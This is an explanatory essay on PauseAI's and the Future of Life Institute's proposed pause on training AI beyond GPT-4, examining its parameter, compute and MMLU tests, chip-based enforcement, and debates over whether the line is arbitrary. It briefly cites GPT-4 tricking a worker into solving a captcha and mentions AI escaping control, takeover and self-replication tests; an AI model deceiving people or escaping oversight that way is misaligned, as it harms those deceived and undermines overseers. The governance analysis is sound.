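# PauseAI's "No Training Beyond GPT-4" Threshold: Is It Arbitrary or Outdated?

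## What PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute asked for

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to stop companies from training the most powerful AI systems until people know how to build them safely. For much of its existence, it has argued that nobody should train a system more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that the American company OpenAI released in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published shortly before PauseAI existed, used the same limit and called on AI companies to stop training above it for at least six months. Critics call this limit arbitrary, hard to measure and long since overtaken. How far they are right depends partly on what the two organisations wrote, and PauseAI has rewritten its text several times.

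A language model like GPT-4 contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the number of parameters is a measure of the model's size. Training adjusts these parameters using huge quantities of text. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). OpenAI never published the figure for GPT-4, but it is estimated at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

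Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014, has more funding and works on large-scale risks from new technologies, including nuclear weapons and AI. The two organisations are separate, but PauseAI announced in September 2025 that it had received funding from FLI. By then PauseAI had over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries.

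### How PauseAI's wording changed

PauseAI's demands did not initially include a technical limit. For its first protest, outside Microsoft's Brussels office on 23 May 2023, PauseAI (2023) asked governments to hold a summit and to "pause AI development until we are sufficiently prepared". It cited the FLI letter as evidence that experts wanted a pause, but did not include the letter's GPT-4 threshold in its own demand.

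The GPT-4 threshold had appeared by July, when Barten and Meindertsma proposed in a *TIME* opinion piece that governments prohibit training any model "with capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4". Otto Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about extinction risks. Regulators would judge a model's likely capabilities by its training compute, "corrected over time for improvements in algorithmic efficiency". For example, if better methods let a developer reach GPT-4's abilities with a quarter of the original compute, a limit set at GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 5 × 10^24 to keep out the same abilities. This early version therefore limited ability and used compute to measure it, so the compute threshold was meant to fall as algorithms improved.

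For a protest in eight countries in October 2023, PauseAI (2023) demanded that policymakers "Don't allow companies to build a superintelligence", meaning a system far beyond human ability. The list of demands did not mention GPT-4, but it referred readers to the group's full proposal. An index of PauseAI's website from around early 2024 summarizes that proposal in one line as a call for a "temporary pause on the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". The Wikipedia article *PauseAI* quotes nearly the same goal from the proposal as it stood on 2 May 2024, without the word "temporary".

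Numbers appear in the version of 9 October 2024. There PauseAI (2024) defined "more powerful than GPT-4" as covering every model that meets one of these descriptions:

1. it has more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters;
2. its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP;
3. its capabilities are expected to exceed GPT-4's.

Four months later, in the version of 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) no longer named GPT-4. It asked for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems" and changed the third test from a comparison with GPT-4 to an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects. The other two tests stayed the same. OpenAI had reported a score very close to 86% for GPT-4, so the limit stayed more or less where it had been, although someone who read only the new headline could easily think that PauseAI had dropped the GPT-4 threshold.

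The revision also changed what the three tests define, from "more powerful than GPT-4" in the October text to "general AI models" in the February text. Read literally, the new wording counts any large enough model as general. The next sentence of the February text exempts narrow systems, so the intention is clear enough, but a regulator would need another definition of "general" to apply the rule to a very large single-purpose model.

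PauseAI made a similar change to its FAQ but did not record the date. In the older version, PauseAI answers the question of whether it wants to ban all AI by saying that it is calling for a ban on "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". In the newer version, it calls for a ban on "more powerful general AI systems", without specifying what they must be more powerful than. This could mean more powerful than whatever exists at the time, which would make the threshold move, or readers could rely on the fixed numbers in the proposal.

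In September 2025 PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from its public statement, which over 700 people had signed. The statement now asks for a treaty that halts the training of the strongest general AI systems "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. Some readers had taken "temporary" to mean that the safety problem would be solved fairly soon, and PauseAI did not want to predict that. It called the edit a clarification, not a change of position, and let signatories withdraw their names. That description seems fair, since the October 2024 proposal had already allowed for a pause that never ends. However, a website index from early 2026 still includes the summary in which PauseAI calls the pause temporary.

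A third-party database dates a later version of the proposal to 5 April 2026. In the passages it quotes, PauseAI (2026) named the proposed regulator the AI Safety Agency (AISA) and added veto powers. A large enough coalition of countries could block the deployment of even a *safe* superhuman system, or object to the instructions and values its builders gave it. None of the database's five quotations includes a limit on parameters, compute or exam scores, so it is unclear whether the 2026 version still includes the three tests. The last version known to contain them is from February 2025.

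### What the proposal forbids and what it allows

The proposal has several parts, though critics often treat it as a single number or as a ban on AI. In one respect, it is stricter than its headline.

A model falls under the rule if it meets any one of the three tests. A small model trained with very little compute would be covered if it were likely to score 87% on MMLU, and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be covered even if it turned out badly. Each test is meant to catch models that the others miss, but together they also cover systems that nobody would call more powerful than GPT-4. The compute limit, for example, is less than half of what GPT-4 is thought to have used. The third test also depends on a forecast, since it concerns capabilities "expected" of a model before training.

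In both dated versions, PauseAI also wants a second rule with a much lower threshold, under which an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve new training runs above "a certain size (e.g. 1 billion parameters)". That is a thousandth of the size in the first test. The figure is only an example, but it shows the scale PauseAI had in mind, and plenty of modest models are larger. Developers could still train such models if they got permission. PauseAI says in its FAQ that most future AI models "will remain legal", which is compatible with this rule, but in many cases they would be legal only with a licence.

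The agency would also approve the deployment of finished models. Independent teams would test each model for dangerous capabilities, and only models without them could be released. PauseAI added that relying fully on such evaluations "is not enough", which helps explain why it also wants limits on training.

Narrow AI is exempt. The example in the text is image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

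PauseAI would also allow training above the line if its safety "can be guaranteed", which is a very high bar. The group wrote that the problem of making advanced AI reliably do what people intend (the alignment problem) may have no solution, and "in that case, we should never allow training of such systems". Even safe systems would need strong democratic control, because PauseAI considers a superintelligence too powerful for one company or country.

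Any government could adopt these rules immediately, and PauseAI singled out the United States and California, where most of the leading companies are. But it did not expect countries to hold back for long while others went ahead, so its main demand is a treaty. In the 2024 version of the proposal, PauseAI wanted all UN member states to sign it. By February 2025 the group had become impatient with summits and wanted a new, faster process that no single country could veto. It listed nine ways to check compliance, including tracking the specialised chips used for training, rewarding whistleblowers, monitoring electricity use, and inspecting data centres and chip factories.

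### The six-month letter

FLI's letter is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out, and 27,565 people had signed it by early May. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, advised on the text and signed it. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. The signatories wanted every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 at once, and to hold off for six months or longer. Systems already in use could stay in use, and other AI research could continue. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio stressed that the request covered only systems that did not yet exist.

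The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI both proposed unconditional pauses, which would start immediately at a fixed threshold, whatever tests of the models show. A conditional pause would begin only once tests found a specified level of danger. Both proposals also refer to GPT-4, but otherwise they have less in common than the shared word "pause" suggests.

| | Future of Life Institute, letter of 22 March 2023 | PauseAI, proposal of 4 February 2025 |
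|---|---|---|
| Who should act | All AI labs; governments if the labs do not agree quickly | Governments, singly at first and then together |
| Length | At least six months | No fixed term |
| Legal form | A voluntary pause, "public and verifiable", with a government moratorium as the fallback | National law and a binding treaty, with an international agency |
| Definition of the line | "More powerful than GPT-4", without figures | Over 10^12 parameters, or over 10^25 FLOP, or an expected score above 86% on MMLU |
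| What the time is for | Labs and outside experts write shared safety protocols; policymakers set up regulators, audits and liability rules | Learning to build such systems safely and to keep them under democratic control |
| Condition for ending | None beyond the minimum term | A guarantee of safety, plus democratic control; possibly never |

The letter said little about enforcement or about what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Fortune (2023) noted that it asked for a verifiable pause but gave no method of verification. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had to address the complaint about the threshold within days. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) include the objection that "we don't even know what 'more powerful than GPT-4' means." FLI replied that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so a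 pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold".

FLI's FAQ answer names a quantity to measure but gives no number, and the phrase "for example" leaves even the choice of quantity open. Elsewhere in the same FAQ, FLI described its request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different measure if "larger" refers to parameters. This vagueness may not have mattered much in a letter meant to start negotiations among a handful of companies, since they all knew roughly which of their projects it was about, but a law would have to be more precise. In October 2024, PauseAI supplied the numbers that FLI had left out.

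The length of the pause sat awkwardly with the letter's own reasoning. Its signatories held that nobody should develop powerful systems without well-founded confidence that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. Six months is a date, and confidence is a condition; nothing guarantees that they arrive together. Future of Life Institute staff conceded that the work they had in mind "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and presented the pause as a way of gathering political will. (FLI's own later demand, a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, has conditions in place of a term.)

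### Aaronson's questions

This mismatch bothered Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he wrote that he did not find extreme caution about AI absurd and could imagine supporting a pause himself, but he first had four questions for the signatories. Would their reasoning have stopped the printing press, or any other new technology? Why six months, and not six weeks or six years? When would anyone know that it was safe to resume, or at least that pausing had become the riskier choice? And how could people who had been mocking GPT as unimpressive now call it a danger to humanity?

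Aaronson had heard one candid answer to the second question, from a colleague who had signed the letter. The colleague said that academics had started writing papers on the safety of ChatGPT, that GPT-4 had made the work obsolete a few months later, and that they did not want the same thing to happen with GPT-5. Aaronson remarked that six months might not save civilisation but was about the right length of time for getting papers into conferences.

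Aaronson thought one camp could answer all four, namely the followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had just argued in *TIME* for a complete shutdown. They thought six months was far too short but better than nothing, and that it would be safe to continue only when people understood AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why the systems would do no harm. Aaronson did not share this view, but he found it consistent.

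PauseAI's position is close to this one, but it sets no fixed length for the pause, so the question "why six months?" doesn't apply. The question of when training could resume is harder. PauseAI's stated condition is that safety can be guaranteed, or, in the words of its FAQ, that "we know how to build provably safe AI". Aaronson also asked why the precautionary principle would not go on applying forever, and PauseAI replies that it might.

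In April 2024, on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Should we pause AI development* (2024), the host Spencer Greenberg pressed Meindertsma on what would count as a guarantee of safety. Meindertsma defined provably safe AI as AI with a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour, such as escaping human control or helping to make a bioweapon. Greenberg objected that a system able to find security flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, so it is hard to see what a proof of safety could consist of, short of removing the ability altogether. Meindertsma accepted the point. He was not convinced that anyone could build a provably safe system, and said of it, "I don't even know exactly how to define it". He said the bar might be that a system cannot escape human control, or it might be much stricter, and he would leave the standard to experts and the decision to democratic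 governments.

When Greenberg suggested that an AI company might find all this frustratingly vague, Meindertsma agreed that it was a bit vague, but replied that a pause is reversible and the arrival of superhuman intelligence is not. That is a reasonable argument for pausing before the conditions for resuming are known, but it leaves open what evidence a regulator should accept when a company applies to resume. It also doesn't answer the other half of Aaronson's question, which was when pausing becomes riskier than continuing. PauseAI acknowledges that a badly executed pause could backfire, but its rule for resuming requires a guarantee and doesn't weigh one risk against the other. The 2023 *TIME* piece had been somewhat more specific. In it, Barten and Meindertsma wanted authorities to be convinced that a given model would not risk a takeover or runaway self-improvement, and they wanted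 the alignment problem "decisively solved" first. The later proposal included little of that detail.

The remaining two questions are easier for PauseAI to answer. Meindertsma responded to the printing press comparison by saying that other inventions build on electricity and the internet, while AI could discover whole new branches of technology by itself. The other question was about mocking GPT while also fearing it, but PauseAI never mocked it. PauseAI grants in its FAQ that current models do not threaten human existence and that most of the next ones probably will not either; the danger comes from continuing to build more powerful systems until one does. This position is consistent, but it raises a question that was not on Aaronson's list. If GPT-4 is not an existential threat and its immediate successors probably are not either, PauseAI needs a reason for setting the limit some way below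 the level it considers dangerous.

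## How to tell whether a system is above the line

Before anyone trains a model, a regulator would have to decide whether it would exceed the GPT-4 limit. PauseAI's February 2025 text offers three measures for this: the number of parameters, the training compute and the expected MMLU score. These measures differ in who can know them and when.

### Size

The number of parameters is the easiest to find out. The developer knows it before training starts, and anyone can count the parameters of a model published for download. For closed models, outsiders have to guess. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates size from the speed at which companies serve their models and the prices they charge, since smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. It puts OpenAI's GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two, compared with 1.8 trillion for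 GPT-4.

GPT-4o was still better than the original GPT-4, so size is an unreliable measure of capability. By December 2024, two downloadable models with 123 billion and 70 billion parameters also had better overall test results than the original GPT-4. Erdil explains that companies had started to train smaller models for longer, because smaller models cost less to run for millions of users. They had also started to have smaller models learn from larger ones. A limit of a trillion parameters would have allowed all three models.

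PauseAI also doesn't specify which parameters to count. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few parts of the network. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Read plainly, PauseAI's text refers to the total, which is a poor measure of how much computation such a model does.

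### Training compute

For a language model, a simple rule gives the training compute fairly accurately:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training run. For each token, the model uses each active parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

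Meta's report on Llama 3.1 405B, a large downloadable model from July 2024, gives 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3 gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B is at almost four times PauseAI's limit of 10^25, and DeepSeek-V3 is at a third of it. Entering all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and would wrongly put the model above the limit.

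The rule works before a training run, because the developer has to plan N and D to book the chips. It also works during the run. Llama 3.1 405B passed 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through, so an inspector with access to the training logs would have seen well in advance that it was going to cross. PauseAI asks for this kind of oversight during training.

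Outsiders have a harder time, since many companies publish neither a model's parameter count nor the number of tokens it was trained on. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, multiplies the two where it can. For GPT-4, it used the hardware and the length of the training run. Where it has none of this information, it estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the new model's score. Its estimate is the median over all the tests. Epoch AI checked this method on models with known compute by leaving each out in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

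An error of that size can put a model near the limit on the wrong side of it. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the limit, but the method puts it above the limit at 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, also inferred from scores, is 1.6 × 10^25. A factor of 2.2 in either direction gives a range from about 7 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^25, so the estimate can't establish whether the model is above the limit. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Using such estimates is also somewhat circular, because the rule already includes a test score and a compute figure derived from test scores adds little to it.

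Well-informed outsiders can be off by more. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum writer Vladimir Nesov recalled guessing that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its models of that year had used less than 10^26, Nesov reworked the estimate, assuming a quarter as much compute. A regulator with legal powers could demand the real figures, so this kind of error is a bigger problem for campaigners and critics.

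The inspector would still need a definition of one operation. Chips can calculate with more or less precise numbers, and they are faster with less precise ones. According to Nesov, Nvidia's Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. A limit of 10^25 FLOP is therefore looser or tighter in practice depending on the format, and PauseAI doesn't specify one.

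### Five models and three tests

The table applies all three limits to five models. The compute figures for GPT-4 and Nemotron-4 340B come from Epoch AI, and the figure for GPT-4's size comes from Erdil. The developers reported their own MMLU scores, which they obtained under slightly different conditions.

| Model | Parameters (limit: 1 trillion) | Training compute (limit: 10^25 FLOP) | MMLU (limit: 86%) | Above the line? |
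|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 1.8 trillion | 2.1 × 10^25 | 86.4% | Yes, on all three |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 340 billion | 1.8 × 10^25 | 81.1% | Yes, on compute only |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 88.5% | Yes, on MMLU only |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 87.3% | Yes, on compute and MMLU |
| Switch Transformer (2021) | about 1.6 trillion | far below 10^25 | none published | Yes, on size only |

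GPT-4 itself is above the line that PauseAI introduced to define "more powerful than GPT-4". Under either dated version of the text, a company would have to guarantee the safety of an exact copy of GPT-4 before training it.

Two of the five are plainly weaker than GPT-4. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B scored five points lower on MMLU and is over the line only because of its training compute. Google's Switch Transformer, a research model from two years before GPT-4, exceeds the size limit by more than 50%. Google built it to show that a network can have a huge number of parameters while using few of them at a time.

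DeepSeek-V3 scores higher than GPT-4 on MMLU, with less than a sixth of the compute and well under half the parameters. Without the MMLU limit, PauseAI's proposal would allow it to be trained.

PauseAI can reply that an either-or rule is meant to cover too much. If missing one model could lead to catastrophe, while wrongly stopping one costs a company some money, it makes sense to count a model as above the line when it meets any one of several imperfect tests. Researchers who favour compute thresholds reason in a similar way. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them to identify models that deserve a closer look, first through notification and then through evaluations, whose results can inform what the developer must do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, also treats the threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny.

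The "or" argument supports a screening rule much better than it supports a prohibition, because a screening rule can tolerate false alarms if the next stage clears them. PauseAI's next stage is a guarantee of safety, which nobody currently knows how to give even for a harmless model of this kind, so in practice a false alarm means a ban. Nvidia could not have got Nemotron-4 340B cleared for release by showing that it performed poorly on tests. The rule could affect a considerable number of models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that, without a pause, between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of these would be stronger than GPT-4, so not all of them would be false alarms.

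### Predicting a score before training

The MMLU limit covers models that the other two limits miss, such as DeepSeek-V3, but it is also the hardest to apply. A ban on training requires forecasting a model's score before the model exists. PauseAI doesn't say whose forecast counts, and the developer, who has the best information, also has a reason to underestimate the score.

Forecasters usually train a series of small models and extrapolate the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Then they estimate what exam score goes with that loss. Extrapolating the loss works well. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Predicting abilities from loss is less reliable. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose smaller versions scored close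 to zero on arithmetic until the compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when the scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which hides gradual improvement. They may be right, but MMLU also marks answers as right or wrong, so its scores could jump too.

Attempts to predict models' exam scores have had mixed results. Meta forecast Llama 3.1 405B's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, by extrapolating across a ten-thousandfold range of compute, and its forecast was only slightly too low. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed many such relationships and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases.

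Later training makes it harder to tell whether a system is above the line. After learning to predict text, a model now usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after the text-prediction stage but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Anthropic's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored much lower on the index, at 137 against 149.

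A forecaster also can't rely on the trend from one release to the next. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at 13 OpenAI models and found that since early 2026 the loss had been falling about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. A regulator who assumed that the next model would improve on the last one at the usual rate could have greatly underestimated the improvement. This is a trend over calendar time, so it doesn't show that the relation between compute and loss has broken down.

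Putting the limit on the loss itself would avoid the second step. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss "and other measurements" and not cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that loss per token is not comparable between companies, because Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does and so gets lower figures. Measuring loss over a common unit of text would fix that, but it would still leave out reinforcement learning.

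A developer scaling up a familiar training method can probably predict the new model's MMLU score to within a few points. DeepSeek-V3 exceeded the limit by two and a half points, and by only about one before its final tuning, so a reasonable forecast could have placed it above or below the limit.

### What the exam measures

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked a large sample of MMLU questions and estimated that about 6.5% of the benchmark's questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or more than one right option. In virology, the worst subject, they found errors in 57% of the questions they examined. The overall error rate is much larger than the gap between GPT-4's and DeepSeek-V3's MMLU scores.

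The questions have also been on the internet for years, so a model may have been trained on them. Deng and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by hiding one of the wrong options in a question and asking the model to supply it. GPT-4 reproduced the missing option word for word 57% of the time. Subject knowledge is a poor explanation for this, because knowing virology or law isn't enough to work out which wrong answer an examiner chose. Training on the questions raises scores, so it would make PauseAI's rule stricter than intended. A developer who wanted to stay under the limit could lower a model's score by removing exam-like material from the training data.

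Test conditions can also determine whether a model is above the line. Llama 3.1 405B scored 85.2% before fine-tuning, which is below PauseAI's limit. It scored 87.3% after fine-tuning and 88.6% when allowed to reason in writing before answering, both of which are above the limit.

The compute a model may use when answering matters far more on long tasks than on multiple-choice questions. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the cap on tokens AI agents could use per task from 1 million to 10 million improved software engineering results by about 25%. One recent model could reliably handle security tasks that take a human expert 40 minutes when it had 2.5 million tokens, and four hours when it had 50 million. On a health benchmark, however, every model levelled off within its usual token budget.

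Tan, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this to object to PauseAI as a whole, arguing that the group formed when progress came from larger training runs, but progress now comes increasingly from computation at the time of use, which a ban on training would not restrict. The objection is partly right, but in the AISI results, newer models gained more from extra computation than older ones did, so stopping the training of new models would still prevent some of the gains.

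### What counts as training compute

The formula 6 × N × D describes a single training run that starts from scratch and learns from text. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for what else to include. Most estimates cover only the final text-prediction run. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill, would have treated a model as new if its fine-tuning alone took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. PauseAI refers only to compute "used for training" and gives no further detail.

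The compute left uncounted can be large enough to matter. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and regulators usually count only the student's run. A joint article by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the original training compute. PauseAI's rule would stop anyone from training a new teacher above the line, but companies could still use existing ones to train students below it. Artificial data raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Producing it for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of the budget for the main training stage.

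A full count of training compute includes reinforcement learning but understates its effect. The same article reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after it, though this stage used only a fifth as much compute as training its base model, DeepSeek-V3. The total was about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of PauseAI's limit. The article adds that compute for this kind of training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, so it could soon make up most of the total.

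A stricter definition could also count the compute used for the teacher model, the artificial data and every earlier model in the chain. This would close some of these loopholes but require much more record-keeping, and two models with equal totals could still differ widely in ability.

### Checking compute through chips

Compute nevertheless has an advantage over exam scores and parameter counts because it requires physical equipment. A developer has to reserve chips before the run, and the run leaves traces in logs, power use and hardware that an inspector can check afterwards. Despite their criticisms, the Google DeepMind and Epoch AI writers regard compute as useful for deciding which models deserve scrutiny.

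Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, co-wrote the fullest version of this case. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, subtitled *Building the Pause Button*, reject tests for dangerous capabilities as the main trigger for a pause, because such tests only find the dangers that someone thought to look for. They prefer a compute limit, which expert panels would revise using broad capability tests, and they want to enforce it at the chip:

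- **FLOP caps** would have a sealed supervisor processor count a chip's operations and halt a run at the limit. The processors could pass on "receipts" that let an auditor add up all the computation behind a finished model. This needs several years of research.
- **Offline licensing** would give each chip a fixed budget of operations, after which it needs a new licence. A software update to existing chips could introduce this within about a year, but a well-funded developer might tamper with it.
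- **Fixed sets** would restrict how many chips can work together or how fast they can exchange data. This could also take less than a year, but Google DeepMind researchers have since cut the data exchange that distributed training needs by a factor of a hundred.

Registers of chips and identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power would back these up. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could split a large run into many small ones, each under the cap, and that catching this would take coordinated checks across data centres. Licensing also bears on Tan's objection, because a chip uses up its budget of operations whether it is training a model or answering questions.

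These verification methods can check compliance with the 10^25 FLOP limit, but not with the capability threshold of an expected 86% on MMLU. The expected score is a forecast, which inspectors can't verify. PauseAI could drop the MMLU threshold and keep only the compute limit, but a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed DeepSeek-V3.

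## Why the line was drawn at GPT-4

The argument that the GPT-4 line is arbitrary rests mostly on what the line's supporters wrote. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked general questions about AI, such as whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate every job, or build minds that might one day replace humans. It did not name anything dangerous that a system slightly stronger than GPT-4 could do and GPT-4 could not. The institute's FAQ gave some concrete examples: a drug-discovery model that researchers had used to generate biochemical weapons, GPT-4 tricking a worker into solving a captcha, and a suicide after conversations with a chatbot. These all involved systems that already existed, so a ban on training anything above GPT-4 would not have prevented any of them.

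PauseAI concedes in its FAQ that the first models its rule would stop are probably not an existential threat, which further strengthens the critics' case. Aaronson was not convinced of the danger in 2023 either. He could imagine a GPT-5 training run leading to everyone's death, but the story had too many gaps for him, and he could just as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world.

People who call a limit arbitrary may mean that no limit is needed, that it could just as well be slightly higher or lower, or that its position has nothing to do with harm. A speed limit of 50 km/h is no easier to justify than 48 or 53, but towns still need a limit, and crash data show that pedestrians are much more likely to die when cars go faster. No comparable data link the GPT-4 line to harm, so the complaint about harm is the most serious of the three.

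### Why have a line, and why there

PauseAI believes that if companies keep building more powerful AI systems, one of those systems will eventually be catastrophic, and that nobody knows which. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to stop before that system is built, so the complaint that there is no reason for any limit is weak. Many people don't accept PauseAI's belief, but their disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, and moving the line would not settle it.

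In March 2023, GPT-4 was the most capable model on the market, so a line at that level left every existing product legal and affected only the few companies able to build something stronger. A lower line would have threatened systems that people already used, and a higher one would have let the next generation go ahead. The letter also quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point developers might need independent review before training new systems and might have to limit the growth of compute, and it added, "That point is now." *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing, considers a similar line, a US moratorium on training runs that use more compute than the best models of the day.

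This reason had lost some of its force by October 2024, when PauseAI gave the threshold specific numbers. Llama 3.1 405B was already well above the new compute limit, so GPT-4's level was no longer the frontier. PauseAI also gave no reason for choosing 10^25 FLOP over an alternative such as 2 × 10^25, which is closer to GPT-4's estimated compute. Both 10^12 parameters and 10^25 FLOP look like round numbers chosen for convenience. The same is true of most legal limits, and it would matter little if there were good evidence that the danger begins near them.

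Some PauseAI supporters did not insist on drawing the line exactly at GPT-4. In *Why I'm doing PauseAI* (2024), Joseph Miller gave the personal view that a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction was acceptable for each new GPT model, given the benefits. Miller guessed that GPT-5 carried about that much risk and would have been content for OpenAI to release it and then pause. One reader objected that a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Another put GPT-5's risk at around 1%, a hundred times Miller's figure, and considered that unacceptable. Whether the line belonged below or above GPT-5 depended on which guess was closer, but nobody had a way to measure these probabilities.

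PauseAI's leaders have since offered a defence based more on politics than on risk. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), da Rui and Fournes describe the pause as an instrument and say they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. But they argue that a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged set of policy options and "needs one clear, defensible demand". This argument supports having a simple rule but gives little reason to set it at GPT-4, since "nothing above GPT-5" would be just as simple. da Rui and Fournes themselves ask for a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development" without naming a model, which suggests that the movement doesn't need GPT-4 in its slogan.

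### The case for waiting until tests show danger

AI safety researchers and campaigners debated these questions online in September 2023. Most took the risk of catastrophe seriously, but some of those still thought a ban on everything above GPT-4 was a mistake. They wanted a conditional pause, which would last until developers could show that their models would not cause the harm in question. One person suggested stopping development once a model completed 10 of the 12 tasks used by ARC Evals, a group that tested whether AI agents could copy themselves and survive without human help.

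Supporters of a conditional pause argued that starting later would let safety researchers study stronger models, from which they could learn more than from GPT-4. The pause might also last longer, because more capable models would produce clearer evidence of danger and so more political will to maintain it, though supporters were unsure about this. Before the pause, people would also gain practical experience of misuse and other problems that are hard to predict from theory alone.

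A conditional pause should also attract more support. Almost everyone agrees that nobody should build a very dangerous AI system, so people disagree only about which systems qualify. A ban on systems stronger than GPT-4 treats them all as plausibly very dangerous, and few people believed that. Companies would find a conditional rule easier to accept because it would not initially require them to stop anything they were already doing.

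Supporters of the conditional pause conceded that the simple rule has several advantages. It is easier to explain, which they considered important because a public campaign gets about five words to make its point. It is easier to write into law correctly, though governments routinely enforce far more complicated rules. Companies would find it harder to game, which might matter in the long run. It also carries less risk of missing the moment when systems become dangerous, although a cautious trigger for the conditional pause could make that risk very small.

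They also objected that nobody can test a model before it exists, so a regulator who demands proof of safety before training is either banning the model or encouraging the company to lie. This objection applies directly to PauseAI's demand for a guarantee of safety.

PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* partly answers the point about research. PauseAI wants a way to approve certain training runs so that researchers can learn from bigger systems. But approval would again depend on first assuring that those systems are safe, and researchers would need the bigger systems to learn how to do that.

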